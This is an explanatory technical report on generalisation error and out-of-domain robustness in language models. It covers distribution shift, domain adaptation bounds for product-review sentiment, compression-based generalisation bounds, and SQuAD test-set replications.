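# Out-of-domain robustness and generalisation error in language models

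## What generalisation error and out-of-domain accuracy measure

Out-of-domain robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps its error low on text that differs from its training text. A language model is a program, usually a large neural network, that learns statistical patterns from a collection of text and uses them to continue, classify or answer questions about other text. Developers can test a model only on the examples they have, but users will give it examples from other sources, on other topics and in other styles. Generalisation error, a term from statistical learning theory, is a model's expected error on new examples of a stated kind.

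For decades, researchers in natural language processing measured generalisation by shuffling a dataset, training a model on one part and testing it on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, reports that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. But it also reports that models with excellent scores on shuffled data often did much worse when the test text came from another genre or group of speakers, or when the task had a slightly different form.

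### Training error, generalisation error and the gap

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts customer messages into complaints and everything else. It collects 5,000 old messages and has staff mark each one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the collection the training set, each marked message an example, and the mark its label. A loss function measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, with zero for a perfect prediction. For predicting quantities such as prices or temperatures, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. For sorting tasks, the simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one.

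Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, so as to make the average loss on the training set small. That average is the training error. For a model *f* and a training set *S* of *n* texts *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it is

R_S(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A program could bring this to zero by storing all 5,000 messages with their labels and guessing at random on anything else. What the company cares about is the loss on a message that has yet to arrive. Write *P* for the distribution of messages and labels, meaning the rule that gives every possible pair its probability. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a fresh pair (X, Y) from that distribution:

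R_P(f) = E₍X,Y₎~P [ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Learning theorists also call this quantity the risk. With the 0–1 loss, it is the probability of a wrong answer, and accuracy is one minus that probability. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody has all of *P*, but a test set that the developers keep out of training gives an estimate.

The subscript *P* matters because a model has a separate generalisation error for each distribution. The same complaint sorter has one error on this company's messages and another on a hospital's. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy are also defined for a given distribution, and they differ only in which distribution that is.

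The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error, R_P(f) − R_S(f), where *P* is the distribution that the training examples came from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes it as the distance between what you see and what you get. R_P(f) is unknown, so researchers use test error in its place. Under the 0–1 loss, the estimated gap is then training accuracy minus test accuracy (*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, 2022). A message sorter with 99% accuracy on its training messages and 90% on held-back messages from the same inbox has an estimated gap of 9 percentage points. A sorter with 60% accuracy on both sets has an estimated gap of zero, even though it sorts poorly.

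Theorists study the gap because a reliable upper bound on it would let them infer performance on new examples from the training error alone. So far, these bounds have helped little in practice with neural networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 quantities that might predict the gap, using more than 10,000 trained image classifiers. Some predicted it fairly well, but the paper notes that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep-learning tasks, meaning they are too loose to rule anything out. Researchers therefore rely on test sets to estimate performance on new examples.

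"Generalisation error" and "generalisation gap" each have a second meaning in the literature. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) uses "generalization error" for the difference between training and test error, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes the same usage. Štefánik (2022), in *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models*, uses "generalisation gap" for a fall in performance when the distribution changes, and cites Jiang and colleagues for it, although their formula compares two errors on one distribution. This report uses "generalisation gap" as Jiang and colleagues do. The out-of-domain drop is in-domain accuracy minus accuracy on an out-of-domain dataset, in percentage points. For example, a model with 99% accuracy on its training data, 98% on new data from the same source and 70% on data from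 elsewhere has a gap of 1 point and a drop of 28 points.

### How far to trust a test score

A test score is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(s(1−s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many questions. For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the interval is about plus or minus 1.9 points. With 100 questions, it would be plus or minus 5.9 points.

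The uncertainty in an out-of-domain drop comes from both scores. Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 in-domain questions and 87% on 1,000 questions from elsewhere. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.4 points here, so the drop is 3 points plus or minus 2.8. On tests of this size, a drop of 2 points could easily be chance. Comparing two models on the same questions is easier, because an analyst can subtract their results question by question. In one of Miller's worked cases, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this removes a third of the variance.

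The formula is also less reliable for small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests for models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at the extremes. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the interval has zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval (an older formula for proportions) or a simple Bayesian interval instead. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

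A more serious problem for robustness claims is that test questions often come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, against 0.44 without. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-arithmetic problems with many variants of each template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary confidence interval was nearly the same width in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score in only 51% of draws.

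The same reasoning applies to datasets. Three out-of-domain datasets of 1,000 questions each contain 3,000 questions but cover only three domains. The questions measure accuracy on those three domains fairly precisely, but reduce uncertainty about accuracy on a fourth only slightly. Intervals of this kind also don't account for a change in the population, because every formula above assumes that future questions come from the same population as the test questions.

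### Pretraining, fine-tuning and contamination

The complaint sorter had one training set, but language models now usually have at least two. In pretraining, a model is trained on a very large general collection of text, typically to predict words from their context, so the labels come from the text itself. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A base model has been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

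Whether test data are "unseen" depends on which training stage they are compared with. A set of legal questions can be new relative to the fine-tuning examples but familiar from pretraining. Hupkes and colleagues therefore classify each experiment by whether the data changed between pretraining and fine-tuning, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and test, or several of these at once.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It undermines the main purpose of a test set, which is to estimate generalisation error, because the score on a contaminated question partly reflects what the model saw in training. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the training data of large models is often not public, which makes it hard to establish whether supposedly novel test words were new to the model. They use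 the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without verifying it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data the model is later used on. Shifts are usually classified using the factorisation p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where *x* is a text and *y* is a label. Here p(x) describes how likely each text is to occur, and p(y | x) describes how likely each label is for a given text.

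In covariate shift, the kind of text a model receives changes, but the right answer for any given text stays the same. For example, a translation system trained on well-edited prose may have to translate internet posts with slang and typing errors. A good translation of any given sentence is still the same, so one model could in principle be right on both kinds of text.

Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, while the texts that go with each label stay the same. Suppose the complaint sorter catches 70% of complaints and correctly passes 95% of other messages. When 10% of messages are complaints, its accuracy is 92.5%. If a botched product launch raises that share to 50% and complaints are written as before, its accuracy falls to 82.5%. The sorter is as accurate on each kind of message as it was before, so the ten-point drop comes from the new proportions.

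Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same text has a different correct label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is criticism in a software review and praise in a mascara review. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions that professional translators can also cause concept shift by following slightly different conventions, so that one source sentence has different reference translations in two datasets. No model that sees only the words can be right in both cases. It needs some indication of the domain, such as a note that the review concerns cosmetics, to resolve the contradiction.

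Researchers use these names differently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), though they acknowledge that others call this concept shift. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, use "label shift" for a change in the frequency of labels, which is the sense used here. Real changes of domain also tend to involve more than one kind of shift. Hupkes and colleagues concede that a move between domains, which researchers commonly treat as covariate shift, can also change the correct labels. Researchers cannot tell from a measured drop alone how much of it comes from unfamiliar text and how much from annotators who followed different rules.

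### What counts as a domain

Ramponi and Plank define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over it, so two domains differ whenever their texts have different probabilities. In practice, researchers use the word much more loosely. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it overloaded and finds no agreement on what it means.

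Most uses of "domain" refer to a mix of four properties: topic, genre, register and style. Topic is what a text is about. Genre is the kind of text it is, such as a news report, a letter or a telephone conversation. Register is the language that suits a situation, such as the formality of a court filing, and style is the manner of the writing. Linguists distinguish genre, register and style. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) uses genre and topic, on the grounds that genre, unlike register and style, stays constant throughout a text.

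Even standard corpora are hard to sort into domains. Ramponi and Plank note that the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text that researchers have almost always treated as the typical example of news, also contains reviews and some prose. They ask whether Twitter is one domain or several, and prefer to speak of "varieties" of language, which differ along many dimensions at once, including the writers' social background and the annotators' habits.

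In experimental results, a domain is usually just a dataset, so "out-of-domain" means that the test examples come from a different dataset than the training examples. The term doesn't indicate how much the datasets differ or in what respect.

### Three readings of robustness

Štefánik defines generalisation as a model's ability to perform well on samples from distributions other than the training distribution. He uses "distribution" and "domain" interchangeably and proposes to measure this ability by comparing performance across several distinct out-of-domain sets. He acknowledges that the chosen sets may not cover all the domains in which people will apply the model and may be weighted wrongly, and that some of their properties remain uncontrolled.

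"Perform well across several sets" can still mean at least three things: high out-of-domain accuracy, a small drop from in-domain accuracy, or similar results across datasets. An invented example shows the difference. Three models learn the same task from the same training data. The task has two equally common answers, so guessing scores 50%. Dataset 1 is in-domain, and the other three are out-of-domain.

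| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 (in-domain), % | 92 | 86 | 55 |
| Dataset 2, % | 70 | 82 | 55 |
| Dataset 3, % | 68 | 80 | 54 |
| Dataset 4, % | 74 | 84 | 56 |
| Mean of datasets 2–4, % | 70.7 | 82 | 55 |
| Average drop, points | 21.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest score, % | 68 | 80 | 54 |
| Highest minus lowest, points | 24 | 6 | 2 |

A has the highest accuracy on a conventional test, which uses held-back data from the training source. B is clearly best on out-of-domain accuracy, in both the mean and the worst case. C has the smallest drop in accuracy and the most even results, because it is barely more accurate than a coin toss even in its own domain and so has little accuracy to lose elsewhere.

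A small drop in accuracy from in-domain to out-of-domain data is a good sign only if the accuracy itself is reasonably high, and the same is true of a narrow spread. The drop also depends on the difficulty of the second dataset as well as on the model, since a harder dataset will lower the score even of a model that trained on it. Effective robustness partly corrects for this by measuring how far a model's out-of-domain accuracy exceeds what its in-domain accuracy would predict.

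The first reading still requires a choice between the mean and the worst case. A mean can hide one very bad dataset, which matters a lot if that dataset represents a group of people. Hupkes and colleagues describe using worst-group accuracy to address this when training data under-represents some groups. Ramponi and Plank distinguish building one system for several known target domains from the harder task of preparing for unknown ones. One method for unknown domains optimises the model's worst-case performance over a range of possible mixtures of the training data. This protects against changes in the proportions of familiar material, but much less against new kinds of material.

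The choice of model also depends on where the inputs will come from. If nine messages in ten resemble the training data and the rest are spread evenly over the other three datasets, A averages about 90% accuracy and B about 86%, so A is the better choice. The two are equally accurate when roughly 65% of inputs are in-domain, and B is more accurate below that share. A buyer who cannot estimate the share has a decent reason to choose B for its worst-case accuracy of 80%.

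## Product reviews: a bound on error in a new domain

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. It became a standard test of out-of-domain accuracy after *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced a collection of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Each of these four product types has several thousand unlabelled reviews and 2,000 labelled ones, with the labels taken from star ratings. Half of the labelled reviews are positive and half are negative, so guessing scores 50%. An experimenter trains a classifier on one product type and tests it on another, which gives 12 combinations. Learning theorists call the training domain the source and the new domain the target.

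*Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* is a later paper that gives accuracies for all 12 combinations, on part of the same raw data. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) compares seven models, whose average accuracy ranges from 77.1% to 86.5%. The model with the lowest average had these accuracies, in per cent:

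| Trained on | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | 81.1 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| DVDs | 81.2 | – | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| Electronics | 74.9 | 75.8 | – | 81.9 |
| Kitchen | 76.1 | 73.3 | 80.4 | – |

Books and DVDs are close to each other, and so are electronics and kitchen goods. The model averages 81.1% within those two pairs and 75.1% across them. The best of the seven models averages 88.5% within them and 85.6% across them, so better models narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

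Measuring how much error a change of domain adds also requires a classifier trained on labelled data from the target domain. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) made this comparison on reviews of action, family and war films, and found that changing genre added almost no error. Across the six pairings of different training and target genres, a simple linear classifier averaged 17.0% error when trained on the other genre and 17.6% when trained on the target genre. On family films, training on action reviews even gave a lower error (13.6%) than training on family reviews (19.6%), probably because there were 3,402 action reviews and only 1,249 family reviews.

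### Words that mislead the classifier

Classifiers of that period typically gave each word a weight and added the weights up. One problem with using such a model on a new product type is that many of the opinion words never appeared in training, so they have no weight. *Optimization Of Cross Domain Sentiment Analysis Using Sentiwordnet* (2014) gives "compact" and "blurry" as opinion words for electronics, and "hooked" and "boring" for video games. A classifier trained on game reviews has probably learned little about "blurry".

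Other words appear in both domains but suggest different sentiments. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) includes a positive book review that praises a "heartwrenching" plot and mentions the reader's tears. In a review of a coat, "tears" would more likely be a complaint about the fabric. The paper's positive example from the kitchen goods is about a device that stops dogs barking, and it is full of words such as "fighting" and "antagonized".

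Blitzer and colleagues addressed the missing words with structural correspondence learning, a method that needs no labelled reviews from the target domain. It starts from pivots, words such as "good" and "terrible" that mean the same in both domains, and uses unlabelled reviews to learn which other words tend to accompany each pivot. If "reliable" accompanies "good" in electronics reviews and "well-written" accompanies it in book reviews, the classifier can treat the two alike. They report that their version removed on average 46% of the error due to the change of domain, compared with a classifier without adaptation. For example, if moving to a new product type raised error from 10% to 20%, removing 46% of that increase would bring error down to 15.4%.

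Pretraining has since given models much of the ability to generalise across domains. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) added a component meant to make models less sensitive to the domain and tested it on the same 12 combinations. The component helped a network trained from scratch more than it helped BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. The paper's explanation is that pretraining had already given BERT the ability to generalise.

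### The bound and its proof

All of these figures required labelled reviews from the target. Ben-David and colleagues asked what one can infer about target error without them. Their result applies to a whole class of classifiers, for example all linear classifiers over a fixed list of words. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the generalisation errors of classifier *h* on the source and the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is small when one classifier would do well on both domains. Without such a classifier, training on the source alone gives no reason to expect good results on the target.

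The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the classifiers in the class can behave on the two domains. Any two classifiers have one rate of disagreement on source texts and another on target texts. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers, a number between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows why the bound adds the three terms. A classifier trained on book reviews gets 10% of book reviews wrong, and half the divergence between books and kitchen goods is 0.15. The best joint classifier gets 2% of book reviews and 3% of kitchen reviews wrong, so λ is 0.05. The two classifiers can disagree on a review only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 10 + 2 = 12% of book reviews. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on at most 12 + 15 = 27% of kitchen reviews. The trained classifier can be wrong on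 a kitchen review only if it disagrees with the joint classifier or the joint classifier is also wrong, so it gets at most 27 + 3 = 30% of kitchen reviews wrong. The formula gives the same bound, 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30.

The result is an upper bound, so the actual error could be far lower. Swapping source and target in the same argument gives a lower bound of 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.05, which is negative, so an error of zero on kitchen reviews is also possible. The upper bound can't be used to rank classifiers, because one with a bound of 0.30 may do worse on the target than one with 0.40. A high upper bound is also weak evidence that a classifier will fail, since the worst case may never occur.

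### Estimating the divergence

Ben-David and colleagues first derived a bound using a more familiar measure, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of texts. They rejected this measure because it can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and because it counts differences that could never affect a classifier in the class. They replaced it with a measure that can be estimated from unlabelled text alone.

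The divergence between two domains can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source reviews, labelled 0, from target reviews, labelled 1. If it does no better than chance, classifiers of that kind can't distinguish the domains. With equal numbers of reviews from each domain and an error rate *e*, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 2*e*, which is 0 at an error rate of 50% and 1 when the classifier makes no errors.

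The value of 0.15 in the example would therefore mean that a classifier could tell book reviews from kitchen reviews only 57.5% of the time. This is unrealistic, since words such as "novel" and "saucepan" reveal the product. In experiments with clothing reviews as the target, Ben-David and colleagues found that the distance from books or from DVDs was by itself well above one half. Guessing between two equally common answers gives an error of one half, so a bound above that does not rule out a classifier that does no better than guessing.

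The estimate may also be too low. The trained classifier may not be the best one for telling the domains apart, so the true distance may be larger. Even the true distance is only a lower limit on the divergence in the theorem, which is based on disagreements between pairs of classifiers. A guaranteed bound on error needs an upper limit on that divergence, and computing one for linear classifiers is intractable.

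The estimated distance is still useful for comparing domains. Ben-David and colleagues found that it correlated well with the loss from training on one product type and testing on another. Blitzer and colleagues had already suggested using this kind of measure to choose a few product types to label, so that classifiers trained on those labels would transfer to many other types.

When some target labels are available, a second theorem in the same work gives the best weighting of source and target examples in training. Ben-David and colleagues chose values to approximate their review data. With those values, once a developer has more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source reviews, however many there are. The film result above, where action reviews were more useful than a small set of family reviews, fits the case below this threshold,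 where source reviews can still lower the bound.

### Why λ cannot be checked without target labels

Computing λ requires labels from the target domain, because it depends on how many mistakes the best joint classifier makes there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews they treat λ as negligible, reasoning that a single classifier that gives positive words a high weight and negative words a low one would probably work well for all product types.

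This is plausible for most words, but every case of concept shift, such as "it doesn't run" in software and mascara reviews, adds to λ. In the extreme case, two domains contain the same texts with opposite labels. The divergence is then zero, and a classifier with no source error would be wrong on every target text. The bound still holds because λ is 1, but the developer could not detect the problem from unlabelled data.

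### Why capacity bounds are vacuous for large networks

The full version of the bound also has a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a limited number of reviews. This term depends on the VC dimension, which measures the capacity of a class of classifiers as the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers over the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, which have a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they have far too little data to get meaningful numbers from the bound, and they use the theory only to predict how error changes with distance and sample size.

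Large networks have far greater capacity, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of classical bounds largely to their immense number of parameters. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic obstacle, which is that neural networks can often fit training data with random labels. On a task with two equally likely labels, a network that has memorised random ones has a training error of zero and an error of 50% on new examples. A classical bound depends only on the class of models and the number of examples, so it allows the same gap between training error and error on new examples for this network as for an identical one trained on true labels. To hold for the first network, the bound must allow a gap of at least 50 percentage points, so it cannot show that the second does any better than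 guessing.

### How compression gives a usable bound

A more informative bound has to take account of which model the training actually found. Lotfi and colleagues do this by measuring how briefly one can describe that model. Before looking at the data, they assign every possible model *h* a weight P(h), with higher weights for shorter descriptions and a total of at most 1. For *m* independent documents and a loss that varies within a range Δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

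R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m )

R̂(h) is the average loss on the training documents and R(h) is the expected loss on new ones. A model that takes *C* bits to write down has a weight P(h) of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times *C*. The bound works because few models have short descriptions. Among billions of possible models, some will fit the training data by luck, but probably none of those few will.

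Suppose a developer has 10 million documents and measures error as the share of wrong predictions, so that Δ is 1. A network with 124 million parameters of 16 bits each takes about 2 billion bits to describe, and the square root term is 8.3, or 830 percentage points. If the developer can describe the network in 1 million bits, the term falls to 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

Compressing a finished network that far would ruin it, so Lotfi and colleagues restrict the training instead, using a method they call SubLoRA. They fix a random starting network and a random projection, which anyone can reproduce from a short description. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which the projection expands into changes to the network's weights. They then round these numbers to a few levels and encode them efficiently.

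Lotfi and colleagues also had to limit the loss. The usual loss for language models is bits per token (a word or piece of a word), which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. To cap it, they mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. Because neighbouring tokens depend on each other, they count whole documents as the independent examples.

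### The values obtained

A bound for a language model counts as non-vacuous if it is better than the score from guessing uniformly among all tokens. For GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter design, Lotfi and colleagues obtained these upper limits on a collection of web pages:

| Measure | SubLoRA model | Ordinary GPT-2 | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token not the model's first choice, % | 96.41 | 100 | 99.99 |
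| Next token not in the top 10, % | 77.90 | 100 | 99.98 |
| Next token not in the top 100, % | 58.34 | 100 | 99.80 |
| Bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |

The bound in the first row guarantees that the compressed model's first choice is right for at least 3.6% of tokens. This is low for a language model but far better than guessing. It is enough to show that the model learned regularities that hold beyond its training documents, which is what Lotfi and colleagues set out to test.

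The compressed model has a useful guarantee but performs worse than the ordinary one. Its loss on held-out text is 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model's bound of 70.76 bits per token is too loose to be useful, at about 16 times its measured loss.

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that larger models have better bounds. Compared with the smallest model, four larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, have slightly better bounds on bits per token, between 11.95 and 12.10, but slightly worse bounds on the top-100 measure. The larger versions could probably do better, because Lotfi and colleagues tuned the smallest most thoroughly.

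Later work has tried to extend these bounds to models that people would use in practice. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats individual tokens as data points, which gives a much larger sample than using documents, and reports non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of active features in its internal representation, about ten thousand, instead of by its parameter count. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, against 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound is 13.60, against 17.97 for guessing. These results depend on a large enough calibration sample. When the sample shrank from 200,000 to 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 and became vacuous.

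Researchers have also extended the approach to other ways of fitting a model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* covers automatic search for a good prompt, the instruction text that a user gives a model. There are so many possible prompts that a bound treating them all alike can also be vacuous, especially with few examples, so the paper seeks tighter bounds by weighting the prompts in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check the model's answers.

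### What theory can promise about an unknown domain

All of these bounds for language models cover new text from the same distribution as the sample. Lotfi and colleagues leave generalisation beyond the training distribution to future work. The bounds limit the source error, the first of the three terms in the review bound, but not the divergence or λ.

Better mathematics cannot close that gap without assumptions about the target domain. A classifier trained on book reviews and applied to 5,000 unlabelled reviews from a new shop could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the available data would be the same. A calculation that uses only these data gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot guarantee a low error. Ben-David and colleagues note that an absolute bound would need strong assumptions, such as a specific relationship between the two domains, so they state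 theirs relative to the best joint classifier.

One natural assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of texts changes but the correct label for any given text does not. This rules out the mascara problem, but a review unlike anything in the source could still have either label. To derive a limit on the error, a developer must also assume that the target texts resemble the source texts closely enough, or that the correct rule is simple enough to carry over. The limit may not hold if these assumptions are false.

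An unknown domain is harder still, because the developer has no unlabelled text from it and so cannot estimate the divergence. Once the domain is known, a small labelled sample is usually more useful than any of these bounds. If a classifier gets 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen target reviews right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, regardless of the model's size or how far the new domain is from the old one.

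## Reading comprehension: new test sets for old models

A labelled sample from a new domain gives a direct estimate of a model's accuracy there. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected four new labelled samples for reading comprehension and ran more than 100 existing models on them. One sample came from the same source as the models' training data, and it tested whether years of use had made scores on the original test set a poor guide to performance on new questions of the same kind. The other three tested whether the models could cope with text from other sources.

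### SQuAD and the F1 score

All the models were entries in a public competition on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a 2016 collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each example has a passage, a question and one or more reference answers, each taken word for word from the passage. The model has to find the words in the passage that answer the question.

The stricter of SQuAD's two metrics, exact match, is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave):

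F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In one of the new passages, a writer recalls that his family was almost large enough to field "a full baseball team". The question asks for the sport, and the reference answer is "baseball". If a model answers "a full baseball team", the scoring program ignores the article, which leaves three words, one of them correct. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, while exact match is zero. If there are several reference answers, the program uses the one that gives the highest F1. It then averages the scores over all questions, and researchers usually report the average on a scale from 0 to 100. The discussion below uses F1 instead of accuracy, so the out-of-domain drop is the difference between two F1 scores.

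### Rebuilding the test set

For the first new test set, Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles from the list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles used to build SQuAD. They excluded articles already in SQuAD and used the text as it stood around June 2016, so that changes to Wikipedia would not affect the comparison. The other three sets use *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Miller and colleagues matched the passage lengths in all four sets to those in SQuAD.

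Crowdworkers then wrote and answered the questions, with the same instructions, interface, qualifications and time per task as in 2016, and pay adjusted for inflation. Each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article, a small change from the original procedure. In earlier comparisons of question-answering datasets, the annotators, questions and interface differed along with the text. Here the source of the text is the only deliberate difference.

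A comparison like this depends on the models, the questions and the score a careful reader could get. To measure that score, the graduate students and postdocs among the authors first practised on 500 training questions and checked their answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set, a public set that developers use to tune their models.

| Test set | Questions | Average model drop, F1 points | Human drop, F1 points | Slope of the trend |
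|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The last column gives the slope of a line fitted to all the models' scores, with the original SQuAD score on the horizontal axis and the new score on the vertical axis.

### Had reuse worn out the old test set?

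A test set gives an unbiased estimate of generalisation error only if nobody chose the model by its score on that set. In a competition, developers keep the changes that raise their score. Some of these changes may help only with the particular questions in the test set. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. It can happen on SQuAD even though the test questions are secret, because developers still see their scores.

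Miller and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the part that comes from tuning to the old questions. The distribution gap comes from any real difference between the two populations of questions. The rest is sampling error in the new test set, about plus or minus 0.6 points on the new Wikipedia questions. (They call this third part the generalisation gap, which is yet another use of that term.)

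A single model's drop does not show how large each part is, but scores from many models give some evidence. The models lie close to a straight line, and each extra point on the old test corresponds to 0.92 points on the new one. Later models built on more rounds of test scores, so they should have overfitted more, which would have made the new scores level off while the old ones kept rising.

The slope is slightly below 1, so the best models lost a little more than the weaker ones. XLNet, which led the competition, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while AllenNLP BiDAF, an older design, fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. A slightly harder set of questions is a better explanation for this pattern than mild overfitting, because the human readers, who had not adapted to the old test questions, fell almost exactly as much as XLNet, from 95.1 to 92.4.

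The development set gave a similar result, although its answers are public. Scores on it closely matched scores on the secret test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained them directly on the development questions.

The approach came from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, the opposite of what adaptive overfitting would produce. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images. The SQuAD replication had a much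 smaller drop, but both cases suggest that a test set can remain valid after years of competition.

### How the models coped with new sources

On the second question, the results from the other three test sets were less encouraging. Models lost an average of 14.0 points on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, and exact match fell further, by 20.0 and 24.8. The drop on the *New York Times* was much smaller, and some of it may come from rebuilding the test set, since scores fell by about 1.5 points even on the new Wikipedia questions.

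Human readers lost about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, but they lost nearly as much on the new Wikipedia questions, so the change of source itself seems to have barely affected them. Bad or ambiguous questions therefore cannot fully explain the models' losses. The comparison is demanding for the models, though, because the readers were researchers who had practised the task and had presumably read plenty of reviews and forum posts before.

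Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the drops, with little success. Reddit questions have a somewhat different mix of answer types, such as numbers, names and phrases, than SQuAD questions. The researchers took each model's SQuAD score on each answer type and reweighted it by how common that type was on Reddit. This predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, compared with the actual 14.0. The same calculation for differences in sentence structure between question and passage predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and one for the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing malformed questions from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1 points.

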